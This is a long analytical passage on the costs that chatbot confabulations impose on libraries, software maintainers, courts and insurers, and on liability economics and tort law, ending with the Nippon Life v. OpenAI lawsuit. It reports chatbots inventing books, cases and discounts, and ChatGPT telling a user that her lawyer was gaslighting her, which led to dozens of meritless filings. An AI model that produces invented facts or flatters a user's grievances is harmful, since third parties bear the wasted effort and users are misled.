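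The estimate for curl is less uncertain because its maintainers keep records. By Daniel Stenberg's figures for 2025, curl gets about 104 security reports a year, a fifth of them are AI slop, and each slop report takes 1.5 to 12 hours of work. That comes to between 31 and 250 hours a year. The top of that range is eight times the bottom, compared with 24 times for the library. This is still a rough estimate because Stenberg later gave a much wider range for the share of reports written with AI.

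### What would narrow the range

Libraries could resolve much of this uncertainty themselves. For each request, staff would record whether they found the item where it should have been, how long they searched, and whether the patron mentioned a chatbot. If the true share of AI-written requests that cite invented items is near a third, a random sample of about 340 such requests would usually estimate it to within five percentage points. The library in the example receives that many in about twelve weeks. That estimate alone would narrow the range from 37.5–900 hours to roughly 106–575, and timing the searches would narrow it further.

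Staff often can't tell whether a chatbot wrote an email, so it is hard to know which requests belong in the sample. It would be more reliable to log every request for a specific item and count the failures. A library with records from before late 2022 could then compare the failure rates, though only the increase would point to AI.

Court records already contain some data on the time spent. A lawyer who asks an American judge to award fees normally has to list the hours spent on each task. Researchers could go through the fee requests behind the decisions in Charlotin's database and separate the time spent looking for invented cases from the time spent arguing about punishment. The results would probably overstate the typical time, since few lawyers would bother to claim for a ten-minute search. They would also give only the hours per case, not the number of confabulations that nobody caught.

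Developers have the information that is hardest to get elsewhere, which is how often their models send people to an organisation for something it doesn't have. OpenAI already samples real ChatGPT traffic and has a language model grade the factual claims. In an August 2025 test, the grader agreed with human assessors 75 per cent of the time, according to EliteContentMarketer. The company could also pick out answers that tell the user to get a book, a discount or a service from a named organisation, and check a sample against WorldCat or the organisation's own website. It would need to publish only the totals, so users' conversations would stay private. The totals wouldn't show how many users followed the advice, but combined with logs from a few libraries they would allow a reasonable estimate.

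### Subtracting the benefits

All the figures so far include the time people lose to poor AI output but not the time AI saves. For firms, subtracting the time saved may make a large difference. Parekh reports that employees lost 37 per cent of the time AI saved them to correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor AI-made content. If that is right, they kept the other 63 per cent.

A third party can also gain. Holovaty got new users along with the unwanted uploads, and some of those users presumably liked the tablature importer. A library saves time whenever a chatbot correctly answers a question that someone would otherwise have emailed. Nobody knows how many questions chatbots divert this way. If we assume that each would have taken the library 15 minutes, the library would break even at 150 diverted questions a year in the low case, 1,000 in the middle case and 3,600 in the high case.

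The net figure shows whether the library is better off than it would be without chatbots. The gross figure is more useful for deciding how much effort a developer should put into preventing invented titles, because the library doesn't have to accept them to get the correct answers. Even if chatbots now save the library's staff as much time as they take up, a model that answered just as many questions correctly and stopped inventing titles would save the staff 250 hours a year.

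## Who should pay: the economics of user and developer liability

Only developers can save the imaginary library those 250 hours a year, but the library isn't their customer. Economists have studied costs that fall on outsiders for about a century, usually with smoke or straying cattle as examples. They broadly agree that people do too little to prevent costs they don't bear, but they disagree about who should bear them.

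### Taxing the harm or bargaining over it

Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) compares what an investment earns for the investor with what it is worth to society. Businesses care about the first, so when the two differ, they invest too much in some activities and too little in others. In one case that closely fits chatbots, a business serves a paying customer and "incidentally also renders services or disservices to other persons", who can't be charged for the services or compensated for the disservices. For example, a developer sells answers to a subscriber, and a librarian then spends half an hour looking for a title the chatbot invented.

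*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) reports that most economists of the time had concluded that a factory should compensate its neighbours for its smoke, pay a tax equal to the damage or move elsewhere. A tax on titles invented by AI models would likewise equal the damage they cause. Suppose one invented title in a thousand leads to a library search that costs $20. The tax should then be two cents per title, and a developer whose model invented ten million titles a year would owe $200,000. If preventing them would cost more than that, the developer should pay the tax instead.

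Nobody knows whether the true figure is one in a thousand or one in a million. The money would go to the government, so libraries would still be out of pocket unless the government passed it on.

Coase objected that preventing this kind of harm to one party harms the other. Keeping a rancher's cattle away from a farmer's crops protects the farmer but costs the rancher. Similarly, a chatbot that declined to answer whenever it was unsure would spare librarians some searches but deprive its users of some correct answers.

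He also argued that the two sides could often settle the matter themselves. In his example, a third steer destroys $3 worth of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't, the farmer would offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it means giving up that $3. In both cases he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. When bargaining costs nothing, the law determines who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

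Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and make sure everyone keeps to it. If this costs more than they would gain, they won't bargain, and whom the law holds liable then affects how much harm occurs. He mentioned direct regulation as an alternative for smoke that reaches a vast number of people.

Invented books are more like factory smoke than straying cattle, because they harm many parties who would struggle to bargain together. Suppose 10,000 libraries each lose $1,500 a year, the low estimate for the imaginary library, and a developer could prevent all of it for $5 million. Together, the libraries would gain $10 million by paying the developer to do so. But a better model would help every library, whether or not it contributed, so each would prefer to let the others pay. Organising 10,000 libraries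 would also be hard work, and booksellers, archivists and pizzeria owners would need separate negotiations for their losses.

### The cheapest place to prevent it

If the parties can't bargain, the law could put the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, a party economists call the least-cost avoider. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

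The user looks like the better party to hold liable for an invented novel if more than one in thirty requested titles is invented. Looking up a title in WorldCat takes the user about a minute, and a librarian's search for an invented one may take thirty, but the user has to check the real titles too. If only one title in a hundred is invented, the user spends a hundred minutes checking to save the librarian thirty. Below one in thirty, the developer becomes the better candidate, since one improvement to a model reaches all its users.

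Calabresi's test picks out one party, but sometimes both the injurer and the victim can reduce the harm. The economist Steven Shavell studied such accidents, and *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) applies his work and that of others to AI. With no liability, only the victim has a reason to be careful. Under strict liability, the injurer pays even without having been careless, so only the injurer has a reason to be careful. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only for falling below a required standard of care. This gives the injurer a reason to meet the standard and the victim a reason to limit the remaining losses.

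Librarians can limit their losses by giving up early on a search for a title that an AI invented. They would have less reason to stop if the developer had to pay for every hour they spent. A flat payment for each invented title would avoid this, because a library would receive the same amount whether it searched for ten minutes or all afternoon.

A different weakness of negligence is that a developer who met the required standard would pay nothing for the remaining errors, however many questions its model answered. If use of the model tripled, librarians' losses would triple, but the developer would still owe nothing. Under strict liability its bill would triple too, so it would have to consider how widely to offer the model as well as how accurate to make it.

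### A model of harm from confabulations

In a November 2025 working paper, De Chiara and colleagues present a model specifically for harm that AI hallucinations cause to third parties. They compare liability for the developer with liability for the "AI operator". The operator is the user, such as a doctor or lawyer who consults an AI system, not the company that offers the system to the public.

The user chooses between a safe action, which gains nothing and harms nobody, and a risky one. The AI system advises on whether the risky action is harmless. Seven quantities determine what happens:

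- *p* is the system's accuracy, meaning the probability that its answer rests on sound information.
- *q* is the prior risk, meaning the probability that the risky action will cause harm, before anyone consults the AI.
- *V* is what the user gains from the risky action.
- *H* is the harm to third parties if it goes wrong, which is larger than *V*.
- *d* is the damage to the user's reputation in that case.
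- *k* is the cost of checking the AI's answer.
- *m* is the probability that a check exposes an unsound answer.

The AI gives a sound answer, which is always correct, with probability *p*. Otherwise, its answer is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, whatever the truth, so the AI is right with probability (1 + *p*)/2 overall.

Most of the analysis concerns actions that are too dangerous to take without advice, because *q* exceeds *V*/(*H* + *d*). The user plays safe after an unfavourable answer. After a favourable one, the user can go ahead, play safe anyway, or pay for a check and go ahead only if it finds nothing wrong.

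A user who is liable for the harm checks only when accuracy is in a middle range. If the AI is very inaccurate, even a checked answer isn't worth acting on. If it is very accurate, a check rarely finds anything. Let *L* = *q*(*H* + *d*) − *V*, which is the loss the user would expect from taking the risky action without advice. As long as checks are effective enough for their price, the range runs from

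[(1 − *m*)*L* + *k*] / [(1 − *m*)*L* + *k* + 2(1 − *q*)(*V* − *k*)]

to

(*mL* − *k*) / [*mL* − *k* + 2(1 − *q*)*k*].

In a simple example, *V* = 1, *H* = 4, *d* = 0, *q* = 0.5, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.1. Then *L* is 1, and the user checks when accuracy is between 0.3/1.2 = 0.25 and 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The table gives the average results under different rules. The totals exclude the developer's spending on accuracy.

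| Who pays for the harm | Accuracy | User checks? | User's gain | Cost of checking | Harm to third parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.85 | Yes | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| User | 0.90 | No | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Developer | 0.85 | No | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Developer if the user can prove a clean check, otherwise user | 0.90 | Yes | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
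| Developer if the user checked at all, otherwise user | 0.90 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Nobody | 0.85 | No | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

### Making the user pay

User liability produces the right amount of checking, because the user bears both the cost of a check and the harm it might prevent. Harm reaches third parties only if the action is dangerous, the AI's answer is unsound but favourable, and the check misses the error. At an accuracy of 0.85, the probability of this is 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0075, so the expected harm is 0.03.

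If accuracy rises to 0.90, checking is no longer worthwhile and the user stops. The AI gives fewer unsound answers, but nobody catches the ones that remain, so the expected harm more than triples to 0.10. The total still improves because the user gains 0.06 more from acting and saves 0.05 on checks, which together outweigh the extra 0.07 of harm.

A third party loses nothing from this change if the user compensates them in full. But if the user instead pays a fine of the same size, as lawyers often do for citing invented cases, the third party gets no money and is worse off with the better model, even though the user has the same incentive to check.

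User liability also gives the developer no reason to build that better model. In De Chiara and colleagues' economic model, users know the general state of the technology but can't see how much a developer has invested in accuracy. A developer that spent more on accuracy could not charge more, so it spends nothing. The rise from 0.85 to 0.90 therefore has to come from outside the developer, for example from published university research.

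### Making the developer pay

If the developer pays instead, it has a reason to improve accuracy, but a user with no reputation at stake has no reason to check. If the user doesn't check, the expected harm at an accuracy of 0.85 is 0.15.

Suppose the developer can raise accuracy to 0.90 at a cost of 0.025. It will do so because its expected payments fall from 0.15 to 0.10. The total becomes 0.40 − 0.025 = 0.375, which is better than the 0.36 under user liability. If the improvement cost 0.045, the developer would still make it, but the total would be only 0.355, and user liability would be the better rule. Even in the first case, the expected harm to third parties is 0.10, compared with 0.03 under user liability, so they depend on receiving the compensation.

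The better rule can change as the technology improves. De Chiara and colleagues prove that user liability can be the better rule only if it leads users to check and the technology's starting accuracy is in the middle range. Once AI is so accurate that even a liable user wouldn't check, removing the user's liability loses nothing, and the developer's investment is a clear gain. In the example, this is certain when accuracy is above 0.875, but the better rule can change at a lower accuracy if accuracy is cheap to improve.

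Reputation makes the effects of developer liability less predictable. Under user liability, a lawyer with *d* = 3 would check the AI's answers when its accuracy is between 0.40 and 0.95. If the developer paid for the harm, the lawyer would still check to protect their reputation, but the range would shift to between 0.18 and 0.75. They would then check too little at 0.85 and too much at 0.30, where they would sometimes act on the advice of a tool so inaccurate that everyone would be better off if they ignored it. Developer liability can also make users too cautious. If checking takes a lot of effort, some will avoid the AI because they know they won't check its answers and fear being embarrassed by an error.

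Better checking by users can also lead a liable developer to invest less in accuracy, because the developer pays for fewer errors when users catch more of them. A tool that quickly finds invented citations could have this effect, although it would still help the people who use it.

De Chiara and colleagues find that developer liability is always better than user liability for low-risk actions, which are worth taking even without advice. Users follow a favourable answer without checking it, whoever is liable, so liability can improve only the developer's behaviour.

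This result doesn't fully apply to invented books. In the model, the danger, such as the chance that an operation will harm a patient, exists before anyone asks the AI. If a check shows that the AI's advice is worthless, the user is left with the original odds, which for a low-risk action already favour going ahead. But a chatbot that invents a novel creates the problem itself, and a reader who can't find the book in WorldCat learns that it probably doesn't exist. Checking can therefore be worthwhile for a reader even when invented titles are fairly rare.

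### Making the user pay unless they checked

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a conditional rule that makes the developer liable if the user checked the answer and the user liable if they didn't. This gives users a strong reason to check. In their April 2026 slides, they list its advantages as more checking than under developer liability and more investment than under user liability.

How well it works depends on what the user can prove. If a court can see the result of the check, the user in the example keeps checking until accuracy reaches about 0.92, beyond the 0.875 at which checks stop being worth their cost. At an accuracy of 0.90, this lowers the total slightly, from 0.40 to 0.39, but it cuts the expected harm to third parties from 0.10 to 0.02. If they are unlikely to be compensated, a little too much checking is much better for them than none.

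The rule fails if a court can see only that the user ran a check. A user with no reputation at stake runs the check, ignores the result and goes ahead, because the developer is now liable. The expected harm is 0.10, the same as with no checking, and the user has wasted 0.05. The rule might work for lawyers, who could show a court the search that found each cited case, but a customer who asks for a discount has probably kept no record of looking it up.

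The developer also invests less in accuracy than it would if it were always liable. It pays only when a check has missed an unsound answer, so with provable results and *m* = 0.8, its reward for extra accuracy is only a fifth as large. Once users stop checking, it has no liability and no reason to invest.

### When nobody pays

Most of the burdens on libraries and small businesses fall under the case in which nobody pays. De Chiara and colleagues discuss this case in words and conclude that it combines the worst of both rules, because only reputation restrains the user and nothing rewards the developer for investing in accuracy.

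In the example, the user never checks when *d* = 0. At an accuracy of 0.85, the expected harm is then 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.15, five times as much as under user liability. Total welfare falls only from 0.36 to 0.35 because the user's gain offsets most of the third party's loss, so someone who looked only at the total would hardly notice the difference.

This calculation assumes that the user acts only on a favourable answer. Strictly, a user who loses nothing from the harm would take the risky action whatever the AI advised, and the expected harm would be *qH* = 2. The lower figure fits the case of invented books better, since readers can't ask for an invented title unless a chatbot has given them one.

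Developers invest in accuracy partly because paying users dislike wrong answers. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* models a market in which the threat of losing customers leads sellers to invest in accuracy, even though buyers can't see how much a seller verifies.

But customers leave only if they notice a wrong answer. Someone who asks a library for a novel that a chatbot invented often learns from the librarian, after a search, that it doesn't exist. The librarian's unpaid work gives the reader a reason to switch to a better chatbot. If librarians stopped answering such requests, they would save time, but developers might feel less pressure from their customers.

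### Hidden accuracy, small losses and users who can't pay

In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the case for developer liability depends on users being unable to observe a system's accuracy. If they could observe it, making users liable would be enough. They would pay more for a more accurate system because it would save them money on compensation, and the developer would invest the right amount in accuracy to earn the higher price.

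The paper treats hidden accuracy as realistic because developers keep their training data and designs secret. Published test scores are of some use, but a historian can't learn from a general-knowledge score how often a model invents archival letters. Independent tests for particular kinds of request would help, but only if users had to pay for the harm, since otherwise they have no reason to pay extra to reduce the librarian's costs.

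The model also assumes that whoever is liable actually pays. This is a demanding assumption, because even small gaps in enforcement can stop users from checking. At an accuracy of 0.85, the user in the example checks only if they expect to pay at least 92 per cent of the harm. If one victim in ten never claims, the user stops checking and the expected harm rises from 0.03 to 0.15. An accuracy of 0.85 is near the top of the range in which checking is worthwhile, so the user's decision is sensitive to such gaps. At 0.60, the user would check if they expected to pay at least about two thirds of the harm.

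In many of the cases that affect libraries and shops, hardly any victims would claim. A librarian's half-hour search costs about $20, while the fee for filing a federal lawsuit in the United States is $405. The librarian would also have to identify the chatbot, and a court might not recognise a claim for lost time. So in these cases, neither user liability nor developer liability would change people's behaviour much.

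*Some Simple Economics of AGI* similarly finds that companies that deploy AI verify too little whenever liability is imperfect, partly because one company's checking also produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that others can use for free. It suggests mandatory insurance as one remedy. An insurer that charged more for less reliable systems would make the company pay in advance, but the premiums would still depend on somebody filing claims.

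Users may also be unable to pay, like many people who represent themselves in court. In the March 2026 version of their paper, De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that the best rule would change if either party couldn't pay, and might have to include regulation before harm occurs. They also discuss earlier work by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier on harm that consumers cause to others while using a product. Hay and Spier found that making consumers liable is enough when they can pay and can see how safe the product is. When consumers can't pay in full, it may be desirable to make the manufacturer cover the rest.

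Joint and several liability, a rule used in American courts, can do something similar. It lets a victim collect the full award from any one of the parties at fault. Under proportionate liability, each party pays only its own share. Suppose a third party loses $1,000, and a jury puts 70 per cent of the fault on a user with no money and 30 per cent on an AI company. The third party would get $1,000 from the company under the first rule and $300 under the second.

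The size of the company's share therefore matters, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that juries may set it too low for victims to recover much. In the experiment, 199 Americans recruited online acted as mock jurors in scenarios such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. At first, 36 per cent put some of the blame on the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the blame again among the victim, the user and the company.

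In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame went to the user or the victim rather than the company. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that a victim could collect from whichever of them can pay. However, the participants decided alone, while jurors deliberate together, and the scenarios involved scams and lost data rather than half an hour of lost time.

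### Making both pay

Herbosch argues that people who never chose to deal with an AI system should have a claim against both the developer and the "deployer", a term he uses broadly to include a doctor who relies on an AI tool. One of his examples is a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car. He reasons that leaving the loss with the cyclist would achieve nothing, because someone who doesn't know AI is involved can't adjust to it.

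This is less true of librarians and maintainers, who know about confabulations and have changed how they work. But many of their adjustments, such as giving up a search sooner or ending curl's bug bounty, have downsides.

In De Chiara and colleagues' model, splitting liability weakens both sides' incentives because each bears only part of the harm. If the user and the developer in the example each paid half, the user would not check at any level of accuracy, and the developer would have half as much reason to invest. Herbosch's version is less vulnerable because he would judge users by whether it was reasonable to rely on the AI, given what the developer had told them. A careless user would therefore pay more than a careful one. But a court would need evidence of what the user knew and did, and the conditional rule has the same weakness.

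Herbosch worries that full liability could discourage useful AI, because developers don't receive all the benefits it brings to society. He recognises that reducing developers' liability would leave victims with more of the loss, and suggests using insurance or public subsidies to cover part of it instead. That seems fairer than leaving the burden on third parties, such as a pizzeria that has to argue with customers over false claims in Google's search summaries.

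He also argues that developers should be liable even when their system already outperforms people, because they still need a reason to improve it. The same reasoning applies to chatbots that save libraries time overall.

Another option is to make the user and the developer each liable for the whole harm. The user would compensate the third party in full, and the developer would pay an equal amount to a public fund. Neither could leave the cost to the other, so the user would have a full incentive to check the AI's output and the developer would have a reason to improve its accuracy. But together they would pay twice the harm, so people would give up some worthwhile uses of AI.

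For small losses, it would make more sense to drop the user's share of liability, since chasing readers for $20 each would cost more than it recovered. Developers could instead pay into a fund, with charges based on a sample of how often their models invent books, offers or product features. The fund could then make flat payments to the organisations affected. Nobody would have to sue, and because the payments would be flat, a library would still gain by stopping a hopeless search early. But the scheme would need measurements that libraries and developers don't yet publish, and it would be worthwhile only if the total harm clearly exceeded the cost of running it.

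## Can a third party recover wasted time and money from the developer?

Nobody has set up a fund to compensate third parties for these losses, so a third party who wants money from a developer has to sue. The claim would fall under tort law, which can apply even when the two sides have no contract. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as the default way of governing advanced AI in the United States, with courts settling the details case by case unless legislatures step in.

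Under the middle estimate, the imaginary library spends 250 hours a year, worth $10,000, on items that a chatbot invented. Even on the generous assumption that it can prove they all came from ChatGPT, the library would probably lose under every legal theory it could try against OpenAI. There are several such theories, and each would probably fail for a different reason.

### Negligence and the user's own choice

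In a negligence claim, the library has to show that OpenAI owed it a duty to take reasonable care, that OpenAI breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

A third party may be able to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, but this is uncertain. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), developers owe this duty to their customers and may owe it to third parties who use or interact with their products. A librarian who has never used ChatGPT is further removed from the developer than either group.

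Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and don't require anyone to have predicted the details. A developer might argue that it couldn't foresee the harm because, as *Acting with AI* (2026) points out, nobody can predict which specific hallucination a model will produce in response to a new input, but under that standard the argument may not succeed. Even if no one could have known that a chatbot would attribute *Tidewater Dreams* to Isabel Allende, any developer could have known by 2025 that some readers would ask libraries for nonexistent books, because librarians had been complaining about it for more than two years.

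The developer can also argue that the reader caused the loss by passing on the title without checking it. Lawyers call this a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that breaks the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives the example of a user who jailbreaks a model by tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. The argument is much weaker here, because a reader who asks for a book recommendation and then goes to the library is using the product as intended. A court might still divide the blame between the reader and OpenAI.

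The developer's defense is stronger when the user commits a deliberate crime. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The library also has to show that OpenAI was careless, and an invented title doesn't prove that by itself. Under the English *Bolam* rule, professionals aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts. If every leading developer's models invent some titles, OpenAI could argue that it met the industry's standard. American courts usually treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care but not proof.

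In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, published a statement on how English law applies to harm from AI, though it doesn't bind courts. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms, which leaves open whether they are liable for foreseeable ones. Developers could also be liable if they have created a "source of danger", according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. That might help a claimant answer the argument about the user's own choice, but it doesn't change what kinds of loss they can recover.

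### Lost time without any damage

The library's biggest problem is that its 250 lost hours are pure economic loss, meaning lost money or time that doesn't result from injury to the claimant's body or property. Courts in England and most of the United States rarely make a careless stranger pay for this kind of loss.

Staff time is recoverable when it is spent dealing with physical damage. In 2007, after a burst water main flooded a publisher's archive of aircraft photographs, the English Court of Appeal held that Thames Water had to pay for the hours employees spent dealing with the flood as well as for the damaged pictures. A library that receives requests for novels ChatGPT invented also loses staff time, but the requests don't damage its building or books.

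The rule can bar recovery even when the carelessness is plain and the loss is large. After part of a wall collapsed at a Manhattan office tower in 1997, the authorities closed the nearby streets, and a delicatessen lost about five weeks of business. New York's highest court held in 2001 that the delicatessen couldn't recover the lost income through a negligence claim, because the collapse hadn't damaged its premises.

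The best-known reason for the rule comes from a case about accountants. Touche, Niven & Co. audited a company called Fred Stern, and Ultramares lent the company money on the strength of the audit. Stern went bankrupt, the audit proved faulty, and Ultramares sued the accountants for $203,000, as Time reported. Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, rejected the negligence claim. If third parties could recover for a careless slip, he wrote, accountants might face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He allowed a fraud claim to go to a new trial.

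The fear of indeterminate liability in *Ultramares* applies only partly to chatbots. A single bad audit can reach any number of lenders, and each may lend any sum. A request for a novel that a chatbot invented usually reaches one library and wastes half an hour, so the loss per mistake is small and fairly predictable. But the class of possible claimants is even less determinate than in *Ultramares*, because it includes any library, shop, court or person with a phone that a user might contact because of an answer.

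Courts also expect people to protect themselves. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that an auditor owes no general duty of care to anyone but the client. One reason, quoted in *Economic Harm*, a chapter of a torts casebook, was that investors should rely on their own prudence and "contracting power". A lender can commission its own audit or charge more interest. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes a hypothetical retailer that loses millions in Christmas sales because an AI system underestimated demand, and asks whether the retailer's contracts decide who is liable. A retailer can at least negotiate those contracts. The library has no contract with OpenAI and can't charge more for requests that come from a chatbot, so this reason for the rule hardly applies to it.

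### Information meant for somebody else

American law makes an exception for some people who rely on false information. Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law that many courts have adopted, covers anyone who, in the course of business, supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions. A supplier who didn't take reasonable care may have to compensate those who justifiably relied on the information, even for purely economic losses.

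The exception protects only claimants whom the supplier intended to guide, or who belong to a group that the supplier knew the recipient would pass the information to. Their loss must also come from a transaction that the supplier meant to influence, or one much like it. *Economic Harm* illustrates this with an accountant who prepares an audit for a client. If the client says it wants a $50,000 loan from some bank, the accountant owes a duty to whichever bank makes the loan. But if the client says the audit is for Bank B and then shows it to Bank A, the accountant owes no duty to Bank A.

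Cardozo himself had allowed such a claim nine years before *Ultramares*. A public weigher certified too high a weight for a load of beans, and the buyer overpaid. The weigher had no contract with the buyer but knew the buyer would use the certificate to work out how much to pay. When a reader asks ChatGPT for a summer novel, OpenAI doesn't know that a particular library will rely on the answer. It knows that users repeat answers to other people, but under the Restatement's comments, "the ever-present possibility of repetition to anyone" isn't enough.

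The library could not fix this by writing to OpenAI, either. In a 1992 New York case, a lender telephoned the auditors before they had finished their report and told them it would rely on their work. The court still rejected the lender's claim. Otherwise, it said, every lender would get a guarantee by making the same call.

Even if a library belonged to a protected group, it would have trouble showing reliance. Librarians who search for a suspicious title, like lawyers who look up the other side's citations, do so because they don't take the information on trust. Section 552 compensates people who believed a false statement, but most of the burden described here falls on people who had to check one. A bank that lent money based on an AI-written report would have a better case if the developer knew the report was meant for a bank.

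In England, liability for a chatbot's false statement depends first on whether a person or company is legally responsible for the statement. It may arise where someone has adopted, authorised or held out what the chatbot produced, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. Freshfields adds that this is more likely when a company presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. Air Canada's chatbot fits that description well, but it is less clear that a general chatbot inventing a pizzeria's discount does. The pizzeria also didn't believe the statement.

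A person or company named in a damaging false statement may have a claim for defamation or unfair competition, and lost business can count as harm. But when an AI invents a novel, the false statement is not about the library that has to look for it.

### Nuisance and pollution

The harm resembles factory smoke, so a library might try a claim of public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with public rights. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a related duty not to commit "algorithmic nuisance" in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. He meant using computing power to shift the burdens of one's activities onto other people. He was mainly concerned with algorithms that classify and score people, but his description also fits invented titles fairly well.

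Public nuisance is a weak basis for a lawsuit. A private claimant normally has to show a special injury, different in kind from what everyone else suffers. The Manhattan delicatessen also claimed in public nuisance and lost, because so many businesses in the area had suffered the same kind of loss. Thousands of libraries receive requests for invented books, and the more widespread the problem is, the harder it is for any one library to show that its loss is special. A public authority could sue without meeting this test. Some courts are also reluctant to apply nuisance law to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its opioid painkillers.

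### Software as a product

Product liability looks more promising at first, because under strict liability the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, widens this liability by expressly treating software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer has to compensate people for damage caused by a defect in its software.

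But only a natural person can claim under the directive, so a library or a company can't. The damage also has to be of a listed kind:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes

Under the directive's recitals, which explain how to read it, pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. A librarian who loses an afternoon therefore cannot recover compensation under the directive, even as a natural person, but someone whose family is poisoned after following a chatbot's invented advice about mushrooms might have a claim.

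Even that claim could run into difficulty because the recitals also state that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not liable as a manufacturer for printing a health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is also information. A claimant would reply that the defect is in the software that produced it. No ruling under the new directive has settled this question yet.

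In 1991 a US federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, because product liability law didn't cover the ideas in a book. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the death of a boy who had used Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design. A claimant in the United States may therefore be able to sue over a chatbot's design, but most states won't allow a product liability claim for purely financial loss. English law is narrower. SCL reports that the UK taskforce thinks strict liability typically applies only when AI is part of a physical product, although the Law Commission is reviewing the rules.

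The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped claimants prove causation under national negligence law. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) explains that a court would have presumed a causal link if the claimant showed that the defendant had broken a relevant rule, that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had led to the damage. The Commission has since scrapped the proposal, according to *AI*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst.

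Libraries probably lost little by this. They would still have had to prove that OpenAI broke a rule and that the output caused their loss, and national law would have decided whether wasted hours count as damage. German negligence law generally doesn't compensate pure economic loss. French law has no general rule against recovering it, so France may be the best place in Europe for libraries to sue. They would have to prove fault and a sufficiently direct causal link, and they would still be suing over many very small losses.

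### Two bills in Congress

Two US Senate bills from 2025 would move developer liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and allow claims against developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. As introduced, it defined harm to include financial injury, which would remove one of the main obstacles to the library's claim. The library would still have to show that the design was defective and that the defect caused the searches.

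Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from civil claims over errors their systems make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. If a lawyer cited precedents that an AI had invented, an opponent who had to research them would find it harder to sue the developer. The bill would make no difference when a reader requests a novel that an AI invented or when someone without a lawyer files a lawsuit, because neither involves a professional serving a client.

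Neither bill appears to have become law. A New York bill described in *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* would let affected users, but not third parties, sue over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

### The insurer that sued OpenAI

The closest thing to a test case is a lawsuit that Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) filed against OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March. Nippon sued to recover what it had spent responding to the many court papers filed by a woman who used ChatGPT as her lawyer. The following account is Nippon's, and no court has tested it in this case.

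Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon through her employer. Nippon stopped her benefits in November 2021, and she sued. They settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, which means she couldn't bring it again.

A year later she wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen the case. The judge refused in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it.

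Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, puts the total at over 60 filings, but the complaint lists 88, not counting the complaints that opened and amended the second case. In the first case, it lists the motion to reopen and 30 later filings. In the second, it lists 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for the court to accept certain facts as established, with one document on both lists. Nippon says that responding cost it about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 per filing. It seeks to recover that money, along with $10 million in punitive damages and an order that would stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

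### How much of it ChatGPT invented

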